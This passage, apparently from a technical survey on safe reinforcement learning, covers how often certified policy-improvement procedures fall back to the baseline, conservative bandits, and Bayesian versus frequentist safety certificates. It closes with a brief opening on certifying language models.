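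Certifying a limit on rare harms again requires the most data. Suppose the baseline in the 25-state environment has an expected cost of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.08, as in the running example. Even a policy with no predicted increase in harm can then be certified only if the error margin is at most 0.06. Under the original SPIBB theorem, a margin that small requires 91 million visits per state-action pair.

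### Using SPIBB to find a candidate

A practical threshold is still useful for the search. The user can split the data as before, run SPIBB with $N = 10$ or 20 on the search part, and test the resulting policy on the rest. The certificate then comes entirely from the test, so a badly chosen threshold can lower the reward or cause a fallback, but it can't weaken the guarantee.

On the 25-state grid, this requires far less data if the user can run the candidate without causing harm. Suppose SPIBB has found a policy with an expected return of 0.6, and the user knows that the baseline's is 0.4. If the estimate equals the true value, 38 episodes are enough to certify the improvement with Hoeffding's inequality, while the theorem requires 8.2 million visits to each pair. The theorem requires more data because it has to hold for every policy that the search could have returned and allow for the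 worst combination of errors at all the pairs, whereas the direct test estimates one number for one policy.

If the user can't run the candidate, the test has to use importance weights. SPIBB limits these weights by copying the baseline at many state-action pairs, but wherever it changes the policy, it moves all the available probability to a single action. In the four-action example, each choice of action 3 multiplies an episode's weight by 2.3, and a single choice of action 2 reduces it to zero. Over long episodes, this brings back the curse of horizon. Laroche and colleagues included importance-sampling tests in their grid comparison, and these performed best with δ = 0.9, which allows the guarantee to fail with probability up to 0.9.

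## How often the procedure falls back to the baseline

A user can predict the fallback rate before running the test. It depends on how safe the candidate is, how many test episodes there are, and how strict a threshold the chosen inequality sets. Once fallbacks are counted, a candidate with a high return that rarely passes can have a lower expected return than one with a modest return that nearly always passes.

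### Predicting the rate

In the running example, the number of violations $K$ in $n$ test episodes follows a binomial distribution. If the test allows at most $k_{\max}$ violations, the fallback rate is

$$F = \Pr(K > k_{\max}) = \sum_{i=k_{\max}+1}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,C(\pi)^i\,(1-C(\pi))^{n-i}.$$

The candidate $a = 0.3$ has a violation rate of 5% and an expected return of 0.59. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it fails in 89% of draws under Hoeffding's limit of 41 violations, but in only 1.5% under the exact test's limit of 65.

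The average return of the whole procedure is $(1-F)\times 0.59 + F\times 0.50$, because a fallback yields the baseline's return of 0.50. This comes to 0.510 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.589 with the exact test. The table repeats the calculation for other candidates.

| Setting $a$ | Return if released | Fallback rate, Hoeffding | Average return | Fallback rate, exact | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
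| 0.1 | 0.53 | 2% | 0.529 | under 0.1% | 0.530 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 40% | 0.536 | under 0.1% | 0.560 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 89% | 0.510 | 1.5% | 0.589 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 99.5% | 0.501 | 23% | 0.592 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | over 99.9% | 0.500 | 71% | 0.544 |

The best single candidate under Hoeffding's inequality is about $a = 0.17$, with an average return of 0.540 and a fallback rate of 22%. Under the exact test, it is about $a = 0.36$, with an average return of 0.597 and a fallback rate of 10%. The corresponding returns in the section on inequalities were 0.563 and 0.635, assuming that every estimate equals the true value. Chance variation in the test lowers the return by another 0.023 under Hoeffding's inequality and 0.038 under the exact test. A user who never falls back is probably proposing candidates that are too cautious.

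In practice, the user has to estimate the candidate's violation rate from the search data. Suppose 10 of 200 search episodes contained a violation. The best estimate is again 5%, but the true rate could easily be 6% or 7%. Allowing for this uncertainty under the normal approximation raises the predicted fallback rate for the exact test from 1.5% to about 18%. For Hoeffding's inequality, the predicted rate falls from 89% to about 69%, because the true violation rate could also be lower than 5%. The actual fallback rate is likely to be higher than predicted, because the search favours candidates that were lucky on the search data.

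Thomas and colleagues build a prediction of this kind into their search. They use the search data to predict the lower bound on the return that the test set, which has $m$ episodes, will give. Among the candidates whose predicted bound clears the limit, the search picks the one with the highest predicted return. If no candidate clears it, the search submits the one with the highest predicted bound. The prediction is a single number rather than a probability, and a candidate whose predicted bound only just clears the limit has roughly an even chance of passing.

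### When the limit is the baseline's own performance

Many users require only that the new policy be no worse than the baseline, so they set the limit at the baseline's performance. With δ = 0.05, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline then fails the safety test at least 95% of the time.

Small improvements do little better. Suppose the baseline succeeds in 50% of episodes and the user runs the candidate for 1,000. The exact test requires 527 successes, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 539. The chances of passing are:

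| Candidate's success rate | Exact test | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 52% | 34% | 12% |
| 54% | 80% | 54% |
| 56% | 98% | 91% |

A candidate that is two percentage points better than the baseline fails the exact test about two times out of three. If the user accepts a loss of two points and lowers the limit to 48%, a candidate equal to the baseline passes 34% of the time instead of 5%.

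These numbers apply when the user knows the baseline's success rate exactly. Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of it as the limit, so their δ bounds the probability of returning a policy worse than that estimate, not worse than the baseline's true return.

### The policy-improvement experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested their procedure on three problems, each with δ = 0.05: a 4 × 4 grid, Mountain Car, and an advertising simulator based on data from a large company. On the grid, the policy has at most ten moves to reach the opposite corner, and the procedure started from a decent hand-made policy. They compared the capped empirical Bernstein bound, which is strictly valid, with the t-test and the bootstrap.

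On Mountain Car with a single batch of data, the strict test kept the baseline in all 100 trials with 50 episodes, so the true fallback rate is at least 97% with 95% confidence. The formula for the bound explains these fallbacks. The search and the choice of the cap leave only 38 of the 50 episodes for computing the bound. With 38 episodes, the bound's last term is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 even at a cap of 1, the lowest the procedure considers, and the margin for the variance adds to that.

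At that cap, the same term is only 0.013 with 900 episodes, which were enough for an improvement without cross-validation. With 5,000 episodes, the t-test and the bootstrap led to an optimal policy too.

The researchers then ran Daedalus2, the repeated version of the procedure, on all three problems. It collected episodes in rounds of 100 on the grid, 50 on Mountain Car, and 50 to 500 on the advertising simulator. On all three, the bootstrap needed the least data, followed by the t-test and then the strict test. Cross-validation helped early on, but continuing it after the first improvement made little difference.

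Daedalus2 also achieved higher returns than a single batch with the same number of episodes. With 200 episodes on Mountain Car, a single batch gave an average return of about 0.6 under the t-test or the bootstrap, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. These averages include every fallback, counted at the baseline's return, as well as the policies the procedure released. Daedalus2's later episodes come from policies that are better than the baseline, so they are more informative about even better ones.

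The advertising problem is the hardest of the three because clicks are rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) reports that if the policy chooses between the two classes of advertisement at random, only about 0.38% of displays lead to a click. A visitor who sees 20 advertisements therefore has about a 93% chance of never clicking. Even so, the strict test required no more than the 3,000 episodes covered by the researchers' curves. Certifying the advertising policy in the earlier paper took two million episodes. That policy was fixed in advance and only 12% better than the baseline, whereas here the search could look for a policy likely to pass, which probably explains much of the difference.

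The absence of wrong releases on the advertising problem, mentioned earlier, is weak evidence, because its curves average only ten runs.

Theocharous and colleagues describe another way to make a candidate pass more often. They made each candidate show a random offer in a fraction ε of visits and its preferred offer in the rest. A larger ε makes the candidate more like the random policy that collected the data, which tightens the bound but lowers the candidate's own return. They used ε = 0.1 on data from two banks. One bank's campaign had 7 offers and about 200,000 visits, about 20,000 of them from a random policy. The other had 12 offers and four million visits, 250,000 of them from a random policy.

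### Leaving uncertain patients to the baseline

A candidate can also pass more often if it changes fewer decisions. Suppose a new treatment would improve the outcome by 0.20 for half the patients and by 0.02 for the other half. Treating everyone gains 0.11 on average, and treating only the first half gains 0.10. If the user tests the difference from the baseline on the same records, patients whose treatment stays the same contribute zero to the difference, so treating only the first half reduces the standard error by about 29%. The gain is 9% smaller, but its ratio to the standard error is about 29% higher.

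Sawarni and colleagues automate this choice. Their search finds the policy with the highest estimated value and collects all the policies that do almost as well. If these policies recommend different treatments for a patient, the data don't show which is better, and the candidate can leave that patient to the baseline. The search adds a small bonus for each patient left undecided, so a larger bonus produces a more cautious candidate. Five bonus sizes from 0 to 0.2 produce the five candidates described earlier. The procedure tests them from the least to the most cautious and releases the first that passes.

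The researchers compared this method with three others on simulated patients. Two were versions of the 2015 procedure, one with the strict bound and one with the t-test. The third proposed the policy with the highest estimated value and tested it. The treatment helped half the patients and harmed the other half, by an amount that depended on two of their five characteristics. The researchers varied the number of records from 200 to 5,000, the noise in the outcomes, and the gap between the baseline and the best policy.

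They reported three measures:

- The value gain is the average improvement over the baseline.
- The mistake rate is the probability of releasing a policy worse than the baseline.
- The improvement rate is the probability of releasing a better one.

What remains after subtracting the mistake and improvement rates from 1 is essentially the fallback rate.

At δ = 0.05, the new method's mistake rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. The new method overtook the simple method at 1,000 records. From that point upwards, it had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain among released policies, regardless of the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Its improvement rate also remained the highest as the noise increased.

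The new method uses a normal approximation, which gives it a narrower margin than the strict version of the 2015 procedure, so comparing the two makes the new method look better than it should. Comparing it with the t-test version is fairer. All the problems involved a single decision per patient, so the results don't show how well the method works over long episodes.

### A formula for the probability of certification

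For most procedures, the user has to estimate the fallback rate by simulation. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, derive an exact formula for the fallback rate of their procedure, although it certifies a set of training data and not a policy. They start with recorded episodes of simulated robots, including some episodes that exceeded a cost budget. They aim to select a set in which at most 25% of the episodes exceeded it, and then train a policy to imitate that set.

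The procedure works as follows:

1. It learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips and ranks all the episodes by it.
2. Someone checks 200 randomly chosen episodes and labels each one as within or over the budget.
3. The procedure tests selections in a fixed order, from the top 15% of episodes to the top 70%, with δ = 0.1.
4. It certifies the largest selection that passed. If even the top 15% fail, it refuses to certify anything and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

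The procedure therefore certifies something exactly when the top 15% pass. Let $m$ be the number of labelled episodes that fall in the top 15%, $k$ the number of those that are unsafe, and $k_m$ the largest count that passes the test. Then

$$\Pr(\text{certify}) = \sum_m \Pr(m)\,\Pr(k \le k_m \mid m).$$

With 200 labelled episodes, about 30 fall in the top 15%. In a large pool, a selection with 30 labelled episodes is certified if at most 4 of them are unsafe. The probability of certification is then 98% if 5% of the whole selection is unsafe, 82% at 10%, 52% at 15% and 26% at 20%. With 60 labelled episodes in the selection, the probability when 15% is unsafe rises to 72%.

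Haroon and Fleming prove that if more than 25% of the episodes in every selection are unsafe, the probability of certification never exceeds δ, however many labels the user collects. If fewer than 25% of the top selection's episodes are unsafe, the probability approaches 1 as the labels come to cover the whole pool.

In the experiments, the procedure certified a selection on 4 of 15 tasks. On a subset of nine tasks, loosening the requirement from 25% to 40% let it certify eight, while at 5% it certified none. The formula matched simulated certification rates to within 0.019 on average, and the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%, below the permitted 10%.

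Certificates are less trustworthy when the procedure rarely issues them. On a task with a simulated robot called Ant, the procedure certified a selection in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore have the procedure report, with each certificate, both its estimated certification rate and δ divided by that rate, which is the first section's limit on the share of certificates that are wrong.

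The policies trained on the selected data were safe on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many where the procedure had refused to certify the data. One reason for these refusals is that the labels count an episode with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the trained policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also tested the trained policies directly with an empirical Bernstein bound. The bound certified 10 of the 15 tasks in every run, so its margin of error excluded about two of the 12 safe policies.

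### Falling back one decision at a time

The procedures so far release or reject a policy as a whole. A conservative bandit makes the choice again in every round. In a bandit problem, the user repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards, such as which offer to show the next customer. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new actions while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. If the baseline action earns $\mu_0$ on average and the action in round $s$ earns $\mu_{I_s}$, the requirement is

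$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad\text{for every round } t,$$

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. With a chosen confidence, the requirement has to hold in all rounds together.

In each round, the algorithm picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward, because that action could be the best. It plays this action only if the total reward would satisfy the requirement even when the rewards are as low as the confidence bounds allow. Otherwise it plays the baseline. Each round of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to a surplus that lets the algorithm try something new later. If an untried action might earn nothing and α is 0.1, the algorithm must play the baseline nine times before the first trial. With α = 0.01, it must do so 99 times. If α is zero, no surplus builds up, so the algorithm can never try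 an unknown action.

A simple calculation shows the total cost of this caution. Suppose there is one alternative, with an average reward $\mu_1$ above the baseline's. After $m$ trials, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that they earned $m\mu_1 - \sqrt{m\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ in total, while the company requires $m(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. The shortfall grows at first and then shrinks as the evidence accumulates. Its largest value is $\ln(1/\delta)/(8g)$, where $g = \mu_1 - (1-\alpha)\mu_0$. The company covers it with

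$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{8\,g\,\alpha\,\mu_0}$$

rounds of the baseline. Each of these rounds gives up $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, which is less than $g$, so the total loss is below $\ln(1/\delta)/(8\alpha\mu_0)$, however good the alternative is.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round, the alternative earns 0.6, and δ is 0.05. When α = 0.1, the procedure plays the baseline for about 50 rounds and loses 5 in total reward. When α = 0.01, it plays the baseline for about 713 rounds and loses 71. These figures leave out chance variation and the correction for testing in every round, so the actual losses are higher.

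Wu and colleagues measure the performance loss as extra regret, where regret is the total reward lost compared with always playing the best action. For $K$ alternatives over $n$ rounds, they bound the extra regret at order $K\ln(n/\delta)/(\alpha\mu_0)$. They also prove that any algorithm that meets the requirement must lose at least about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case, so better statistical methods can remove little more than the logarithmic factor. The extra regret appears to be higher when an opponent sets the rewards than when they are random.

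Later work changed the assumptions or the requirement. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the reward depends on known features of each action, so one trial also provides information about similar actions. The extra regret therefore does not grow with the number of rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a requirement that is checked only at set times, such as when a manager reviews the results every few days. As checks become less frequent, the regret added by the requirement falls to zero.

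Other versions of the requirement are stricter or apply to a different quantity. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ of the baseline's, so the algorithm can't use an earlier surplus to offset a risky trial. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the requirement to the rewards actually received rather than their expected values, which matters to a company that has to meet a revenue target.

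### Telling the causes of a fallback apart

A user who gets "No Solution Found" doesn't know whether to collect more data, change the search or stop. The candidate's estimates on the search data and the test data help distinguish three common causes of this result.

| Cause | Estimate on the search data | Estimate on the test data | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better policy | little or no improvement | little or no improvement | other kinds of policy, or keeping the baseline |
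| Overfitted candidate | large improvement | much smaller improvement or none | more search data, or candidates closer to the baseline |
| Weak test | clear improvement | similar improvement, but smaller than the margin | more test episodes or a tighter inequality |

The user can check for a weak test by recalculating the bound as if there were more episodes with the same average. In the running example, 50 violations in 1,000 episodes fail Hoeffding's test, but 100 in 2,000 would pass. The exact binomial test would have passed the original 50. Theocharous and colleagues also plot the lower bound at many confidence levels. The user probably needs a stronger test if a candidate passes at 90% but not at 95%, but needs a better policy if the candidate fails even at 50%.

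Overfitting shows up when a candidate does worse in testing than in the search by more than chance would explain. Suppose a candidate caused violations in 6 of 200 search episodes (3%) and 80 of 1,000 test episodes (8%). The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so the search probably chose the candidate because it happened to have few violations in those 200 episodes. Cross-validation can reveal this before the test.

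The absence of a better policy is the hardest cause to establish. If cross-validation finds no improvement however far the candidate may move from the baseline, searching the same data further probably won't help. But a better policy might still exist outside the class searched, or depend on actions that the baseline rarely takes. The user can still rule out a particular candidate, without running more test episodes, if an upper confidence bound on its gain is below the smallest gain that would justify switching.

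All these checks except cross-validation use the test data, so a new candidate based on their results needs fresh test episodes and its own share of δ.

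## Bayesian and frequentist certificates

Most of the certificates so far are frequentist, meaning that they limit how often a procedure errs over repeated draws of the data. A user with one data set and one candidate may prefer to know how likely it is that this policy breaks the limit. A Bayesian certificate answers that question, but the user first has to state a prior, which is a probability distribution for the policy's true cost before any test episodes. The data turn the prior into a posterior, and the user releases the policy if

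$$\Pr\big(C(\pi) > C_{\max} \mid D\big) \le \delta.$$

In a Bayesian certificate, the data set $D$ is fixed and the true cost $C(\pi)$ is uncertain. In a frequentist certificate, the data set is random and the true cost is fixed but unknown, so the guarantee has to hold whatever that cost is. The Bayesian counterpart of a confidence bound is a credible bound, which the true cost exceeds with posterior probability δ.

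### What a prior is worth in episodes

Suppose the limit on the violation rate is 1%, δ is 0.05, and the test episodes contain no violations. The exact frequentist test then needs 299 episodes, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is at most 0.05.

The usual Bayesian prior for a violation rate is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with mean $a/(a+b)$. Each violation adds 1 to $a$ and each safe episode adds 1 to $b$. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 1% after $n$ clean episodes is $0.99^{\,b+n}$. Bringing this probability below 5% takes 298 clean episodes with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), but only 200 with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%.

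| Prior | Clean episodes needed | Chance that a policy just over the limit passes | Chance that a policy with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact test) | 299 | 5% | 74% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 298 | 5% | 74% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 200 | 13% | 82% |
| Beta(1, 199) | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| Beta(1, 299) | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The Beta(1, 99) prior has the same effect as adding about 100 safe episodes to the data. It makes fallbacks rarer for good policies, but a policy just over the limit passes 13% of the time. No method can avoid this problem, because any rule that accepts a policy after fewer than 299 episodes, all of them safe, will pass such a policy more than 5% of the time. The last row shows the extreme case, in which the user is confident enough to release the policy without testing it.

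The Bayesian guarantee holds if the prior is right. If the violation rates of the user's candidates follow Beta(1, 99), a third of the candidates will pass, and just under 5% of those that pass will be unsafe. If the candidates are worse than the prior assumes, with rates that follow Beta(1, 19) and average 5%, the unsafe share under the Bayesian rule rises to 11%. The exact test does not bound this share. If every candidate has a rate of 1.2%, every certificate is wrong under either method, but the Bayesian rule certifies 9% of candidates and the exact test certifies 3%.

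A prior based on earlier policies can easily be too favourable, because an optimiser may find behaviour that none of those policies showed. A sceptical prior errs towards caution. Beta(2, 99), with a mean of about 2%, requires 373 clean episodes, more than the exact test does.

In the running example, with a limit of 8% and 1,000 episodes, the exact test and a uniform prior both allow 65 violations. A Beta(2, 98) prior, centred on the baseline's violation rate of 2%, allows 71, which raises the reward from 0.635 to 0.653. It also raises the chance of passing a policy just over the limit from about 4% to 16%. With 10,000 episodes, the same prior would add only about 0.002 to the reward. An informative prior therefore has the largest effect when there are too few data to correct it if it is wrong.

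The uniform prior is nearly harmless here, since its credible bound equals the exact binomial bound for the same violations and one extra safe episode. Wienhöft and colleagues used uniform priors in their tightest bound for SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline where data are scarce. The prior has almost no influence with the millions of visits this bound requires, but it could matter at practical thresholds of 10 or 20 visits. A uniform prior on each answer in a chain of yes-or-no questions also favours the states that come first, giving the first state an average probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8.

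### The percentile criterion

In reinforcement learning, the uncertain quantity is often the whole environment rather than one violation rate. The user can put a prior on the transition probabilities, update it with the recorded steps, and look for the policy with the best credible lower bound on its return:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr\big(J_M(\pi) \ge y \mid D\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

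where $M$ is an environment drawn from the posterior. Delage and Mannor studied this percentile criterion in 2010. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) identifies it with value at risk, a measure from finance, applied to uncertainty about the model. At a confidence level of 100%, it becomes planning for the worst case.

Under this criterion, the user can search and certify with the same data. The posterior already accounts for all the data, so the bound holds for whichever policy the search picks, without a union bound. Suppose a user tests 100 candidates, each on its own episodes, and sees no violations. With a limit of 1%, a union bound requires 757 episodes per candidate instead of 299. The Bayesian rule with the Beta(1, 99) prior requires 200 per candidate, the same as for a single candidate. But this saving also depends on the prior. If all 100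 candidates have a violation rate of 1.2%, at least one is almost certain to pass the Bayesian rule.

The optimisation is NP-hard in general. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes an approximation by Delage and Mannor whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the least visited state-action pair. The approximation can therefore be inaccurate if the baseline rarely takes some actions. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends hierarchical models, which let a user learn about one state from data on others, even when there are far fewer recorded steps than states.

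### Error regions from a posterior

A common way to approximate the percentile criterion is to build an error region from the posterior and plan for the worst model in it. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) compared two such regions with the Hoeffding-based region from the section on learned models.

Their first method draws many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior. For each state-action pair, it finds the smallest region around the average that contains all but a small share of the draws. That share is δ divided by the number of pairs, so this method still uses a union bound.

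The second method, RSVF, uses the fact that the region only has to be safe for the policy the user ends up with. It starts from a guess at the value of each state, builds regions that give a valid lower bound for those values, and solves for the best policy. If the regions don't cover the new policy's values, it adds them to the values the regions must cover and repeats. The loop may never end, but the user can stop it and use the first method for the remaining state-action pairs.

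A rough calculation shows how much tighter a Bayesian bound can be than a frequentist one. Suppose an action leads to five states worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its 100 recorded visits are spread evenly among them, so the estimated value is 3. At δ = 0.05, the worst model in Hoeffding's region has 18% of the total probability shifted from the best state to the worst, which gives a lower bound of 2.28. With a uniform prior, the 5% quantile of the posterior over the action's value is about 2.77.

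Most of this gain comes from bounding one number instead of protecting against every possible set of values, not from the prior. A frequentist who knew the five values in advance could also get about 2.77 by using the normal approximation. The Bayesian approach also lets the analyst choose which number to bound after seeing the data, whereas a frequentist would have to split the data or widen the margin.

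Petrik and Russell tested the methods on 200 simulated data sets with five next states and 95% confidence. Hoeffding's region and the first Bayesian region never gave a lower bound above the true return. RSVF did so 5% of the time, exactly the error rate that 95% confidence allows, and had the tightest bounds of the three. But the researchers drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the methods used, so the test couldn't measure the effect of a wrong prior.

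On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, the first Bayesian region was only slightly tighter than Hoeffding's because the prior was uninformative, while RSVF was much tighter. Both Bayesian methods did better with an informative prior, in a model of a growing animal population. None of the bounds failed on either problem, so even RSVF was more conservative than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality also had an advantage in the comparison, because Petrik and Russell applied it as if transitions missing from the data were impossible.

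A Bayesian region can be very loose too. In an example from *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy earns 0.25 in two outcomes and loses 1 in a third, which has a posterior mean probability of about 5%. The expected return is 0.19. With δ = 0.2, the credible region guarantees only 0.025, but the exact 20% quantile of the return is 0.153. The guarantee is so much lower because the region allows errors in every direction and the guarantee is calculated for the most harmful one.

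### Learning from demonstrations

The largest reported gain over a frequentist bound comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward from an expert's behaviour. The user wants an upper bound on a policy's loss, which is how far its return falls below the best policy's under the expert's true reward.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew many reward functions from the posterior given the demonstrations, calculated the policy's loss under each, and took a high quantile of these losses as the bound. They added a 95% confidence margin, but it covers only the error from the limited number of draws, so more computing time shrinks the margin even without new demonstrations.

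Experiments on 200 random grid-navigation problems compared the bound with an earlier Hoeffding-style frequentist bound. The table shows the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true loss.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian bound, 95% quantile | Frequentist bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |

The Bayesian bound held in 98% of trials. Brown and Niekum calculate that the frequentist bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the Bayesian bound was after one. But rewards on these grids lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no loss can exceed 20. The frequentist bound was therefore uninformative at all of these sample sizes, and beating it by a factor of 150 is little evidence that the Bayesian bound is tight. A simpler worst-case bound, based on how often the expert and the policy visit each type of terrain,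 is a better comparison, although it isn't strictly guaranteed with few demonstrations. The Bayesian bound was often about four times tighter than this simpler bound.

After one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator, the Bayesian bound gave the highest rank to a policy that never crashed and the lowest to one that deliberately hit other cars. The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last, mainly because that policy favoured the right lane, while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random.

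These results depend on the prior and on the assumed relation between the expert's actions and the reward. The parameter $c$ sets how reliably the expert is assumed to pick good actions. When the simulated expert acted at random 20% of the time, values of $c$ up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but $c = 50$ often gave bounds below the true loss. Earlier studies of expert demonstrations had used values from 25 to 500, so a user could easily have chosen 50. More demonstrations can correct a poor prior, but if $c$ is wrong, they only narrow the posterior without correcting the error.

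### Policies for which there is no frequentist test

Sometimes the data can't support a frequentist certificate without strong assumptions. During the Vietnam War, the US military used fixed tables to convert 20 scores for each region into a security rating from 1 to 5, which influenced where commanders ordered air strikes. Two regions with the same scores always got the same rating, so the records don't show what a different rating would have done. Importance weighting can't estimate this because the baseline policy never assigned those regions any other rating.

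*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2023) fills this gap with a prior under which regions with similar scores are expected to respond similarly. For each group of regions and each possible rating, the posterior gives an expected gain and a probability of harm, meaning a worse result than under the old rating. The method maximises the total expected gain while keeping the average probability of harm below a limit ε.

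This constraint can reduce the expected gain considerably. In one of their examples, a treatment has an expected effect of 10 on one group, with a standard deviation of 10, and an expected effect of 1 on another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The probability of harm is 16% in the first group and below 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large, treating everyone gains 5.5 on average, with an average risk of harm of 8%. With ε = 0.05, the method treats only the second group and gains 0.5 on average.

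When data are noisy, however, the constraint can help. In simulations with 50 to 500 records, Jia and colleagues found that a limit of around 0.05 gave a higher average outcome than no limit, especially with small samples. The constraint kept the method from acting on estimates that were high by chance.

In a test with 200 noisy records and a baseline that left no overlap, a smoother prior led the method to extrapolate further and harm a larger share of the population. The comparisons are with Bayesian learning under other limits and priors, so they don't show how much reward a frequentist method would have given up. The constraint is also weaker than a high-confidence guarantee, because limiting the expected share harmed to 5% still allows a 5% chance of harming everyone.

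The learned tables rated more regions as secure than the original tables did, and they gave more weight to economic and social conditions. Nobody can check how those ratings would have worked, so the case for them depends on the assumption, built into the prior, that similar regions respond similarly.

### Which kind of certificate SPIBB provides

Laroche and colleagues describe importance-sampling bounds as frequentist and SPIBB's own bounds as Bayesian. They start from a version of the percentile criterion that maximises the expected return under the posterior while limiting the probability that the new policy falls short of the baseline. If SPIBB's bounds were Bayesian, a user could read δ as the probability, given the data, that the new policy falls short.

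The theorem doesn't support that reading. Its proof uses no prior or posterior, only the visit counts, the transition frequencies in the data, and a concentration inequality of the kind that Petrik and colleagues used for their error region. The proof shows that, whatever the true environment is, at most a fraction δ of data sets will lead to a shortfall larger than the stated one. Petrik and Russell state the guarantee for Hoeffding's region in the same form, with the data random and the environment fixed.

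Because the theorem holds for every environment, it also holds when averaged over any prior, before the data arrive. It doesn't guarantee that the probability of failure is at most δ once a particular data set has been observed. SPIBB is therefore a frequentist method whose goal came from a Bayesian criterion, and its certificates must be read as carefully as those from importance sampling.

### Repeated looks at a posterior

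A posterior depends on the data and the prior, but not on why the user stopped collecting data. One violation in 472 episodes gives the same posterior whether the user planned 472 episodes or kept running episodes until the result was good enough. Bayesians regard this as an advantage, since the user's intentions don't change how the policy behaves.

But the stopping rule does change the frequentist error rate. With the same 1% limit and uniform prior, a user might check after every episode and certify the policy as soon as the posterior probability that its violation rate exceeds 1% is at most 5%. The policy then passes after 298 episodes with no violations, 472 with one, 627 with two, or 772 with three. A policy with a violation rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single check at episode 298. With a check after every episode, it has about an 11% chance of passing by episode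 772, and it is certain to pass eventually.

The Bayesian and frequentist claims are both correct, but they concern different quantities. If the prior describes the user's candidates correctly, at most 5% of the certified policies will be unsafe under any stopping rule. Policies right at the limit pass more often, but the prior gives them low probability. The frequentist objection becomes serious when candidates cluster at the limit, which is likely if a search pushes them towards it to gain reward.

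A user can use prior knowledge in a repeated test without weakening the frequentist guarantee. In the betting scheme behind confidence sequences, the gambler divided her money among five possible violation rates, and that division works like a prior. If the division is wrong, her wealth grows more slowly and the user needs more episodes, but the chance of certifying an unsafe policy is still at most δ. In a Bayesian certificate, a prior that is too favourable leads to unsafe releases.

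### When each certificate suits the decision

A frequentist certificate suits a regulator, or anyone else judging a policy they did not develop. The developer knows more about the policy and benefits from a favourable prior. A frequentist error limit holds whatever the policy's true performance, so the two sides do not have to agree on a prior. Such a certificate also suits an organisation that certifies many policies from an aggressive search, where past policies are a poor guide to the next.

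A Bayesian certificate suits an organisation that has to judge one policy from few episodes but has relevant records from earlier policies. A hospital that measured the violation rates of 30 previous dosing rules can fit a prior to those rates, provided the new rule comes from the same kind of development process. The Bayesian approach may also be the only option when the baseline policy never varied its actions, though the certificate then largely reflects the assumptions behind it.

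Anyone judging a Bayesian certificate for a violation rate should check how many safe episodes the prior counts as and where they came from. A certificate based on 200 clean episodes and a prior that counts as 99 more is reasonable if a very similar policy ran safely for about 100 episodes. The user should also repeat the calculation with a uniform and a sceptical prior. The choice of prior matters little if the policy passes under all of them. If it passes only under the favourable prior, running the missing 99 episodes may be easier than defending that prior.

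When there are enough data for a separate test, the user can make the certificate independent of the prior. As with SPIBB's practical thresholds, the prior then only guides the search for a candidate, and an exact test on fresh episodes certifies it.

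## Certificates for language models, and guarantees on average risk

A language model is a policy whose situation is a prompt and whose action is a complete answer, so an episode has only one step. The user can have a candidate model answer recorded prompts without showing the answers to anyone, and the test then needs no importance weights. Such weights would be useless here because an answer consists of many tokens (words or parts of words), and its weight is the product, over all tokens, of the candidate's probability divided by the baseline's. If the candidate gave each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the baseline did, the weight would be about 17,000.

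Generating new answers is cheap, but someone or something still has to judge how harmful each one is.

### Training a candidate to pass

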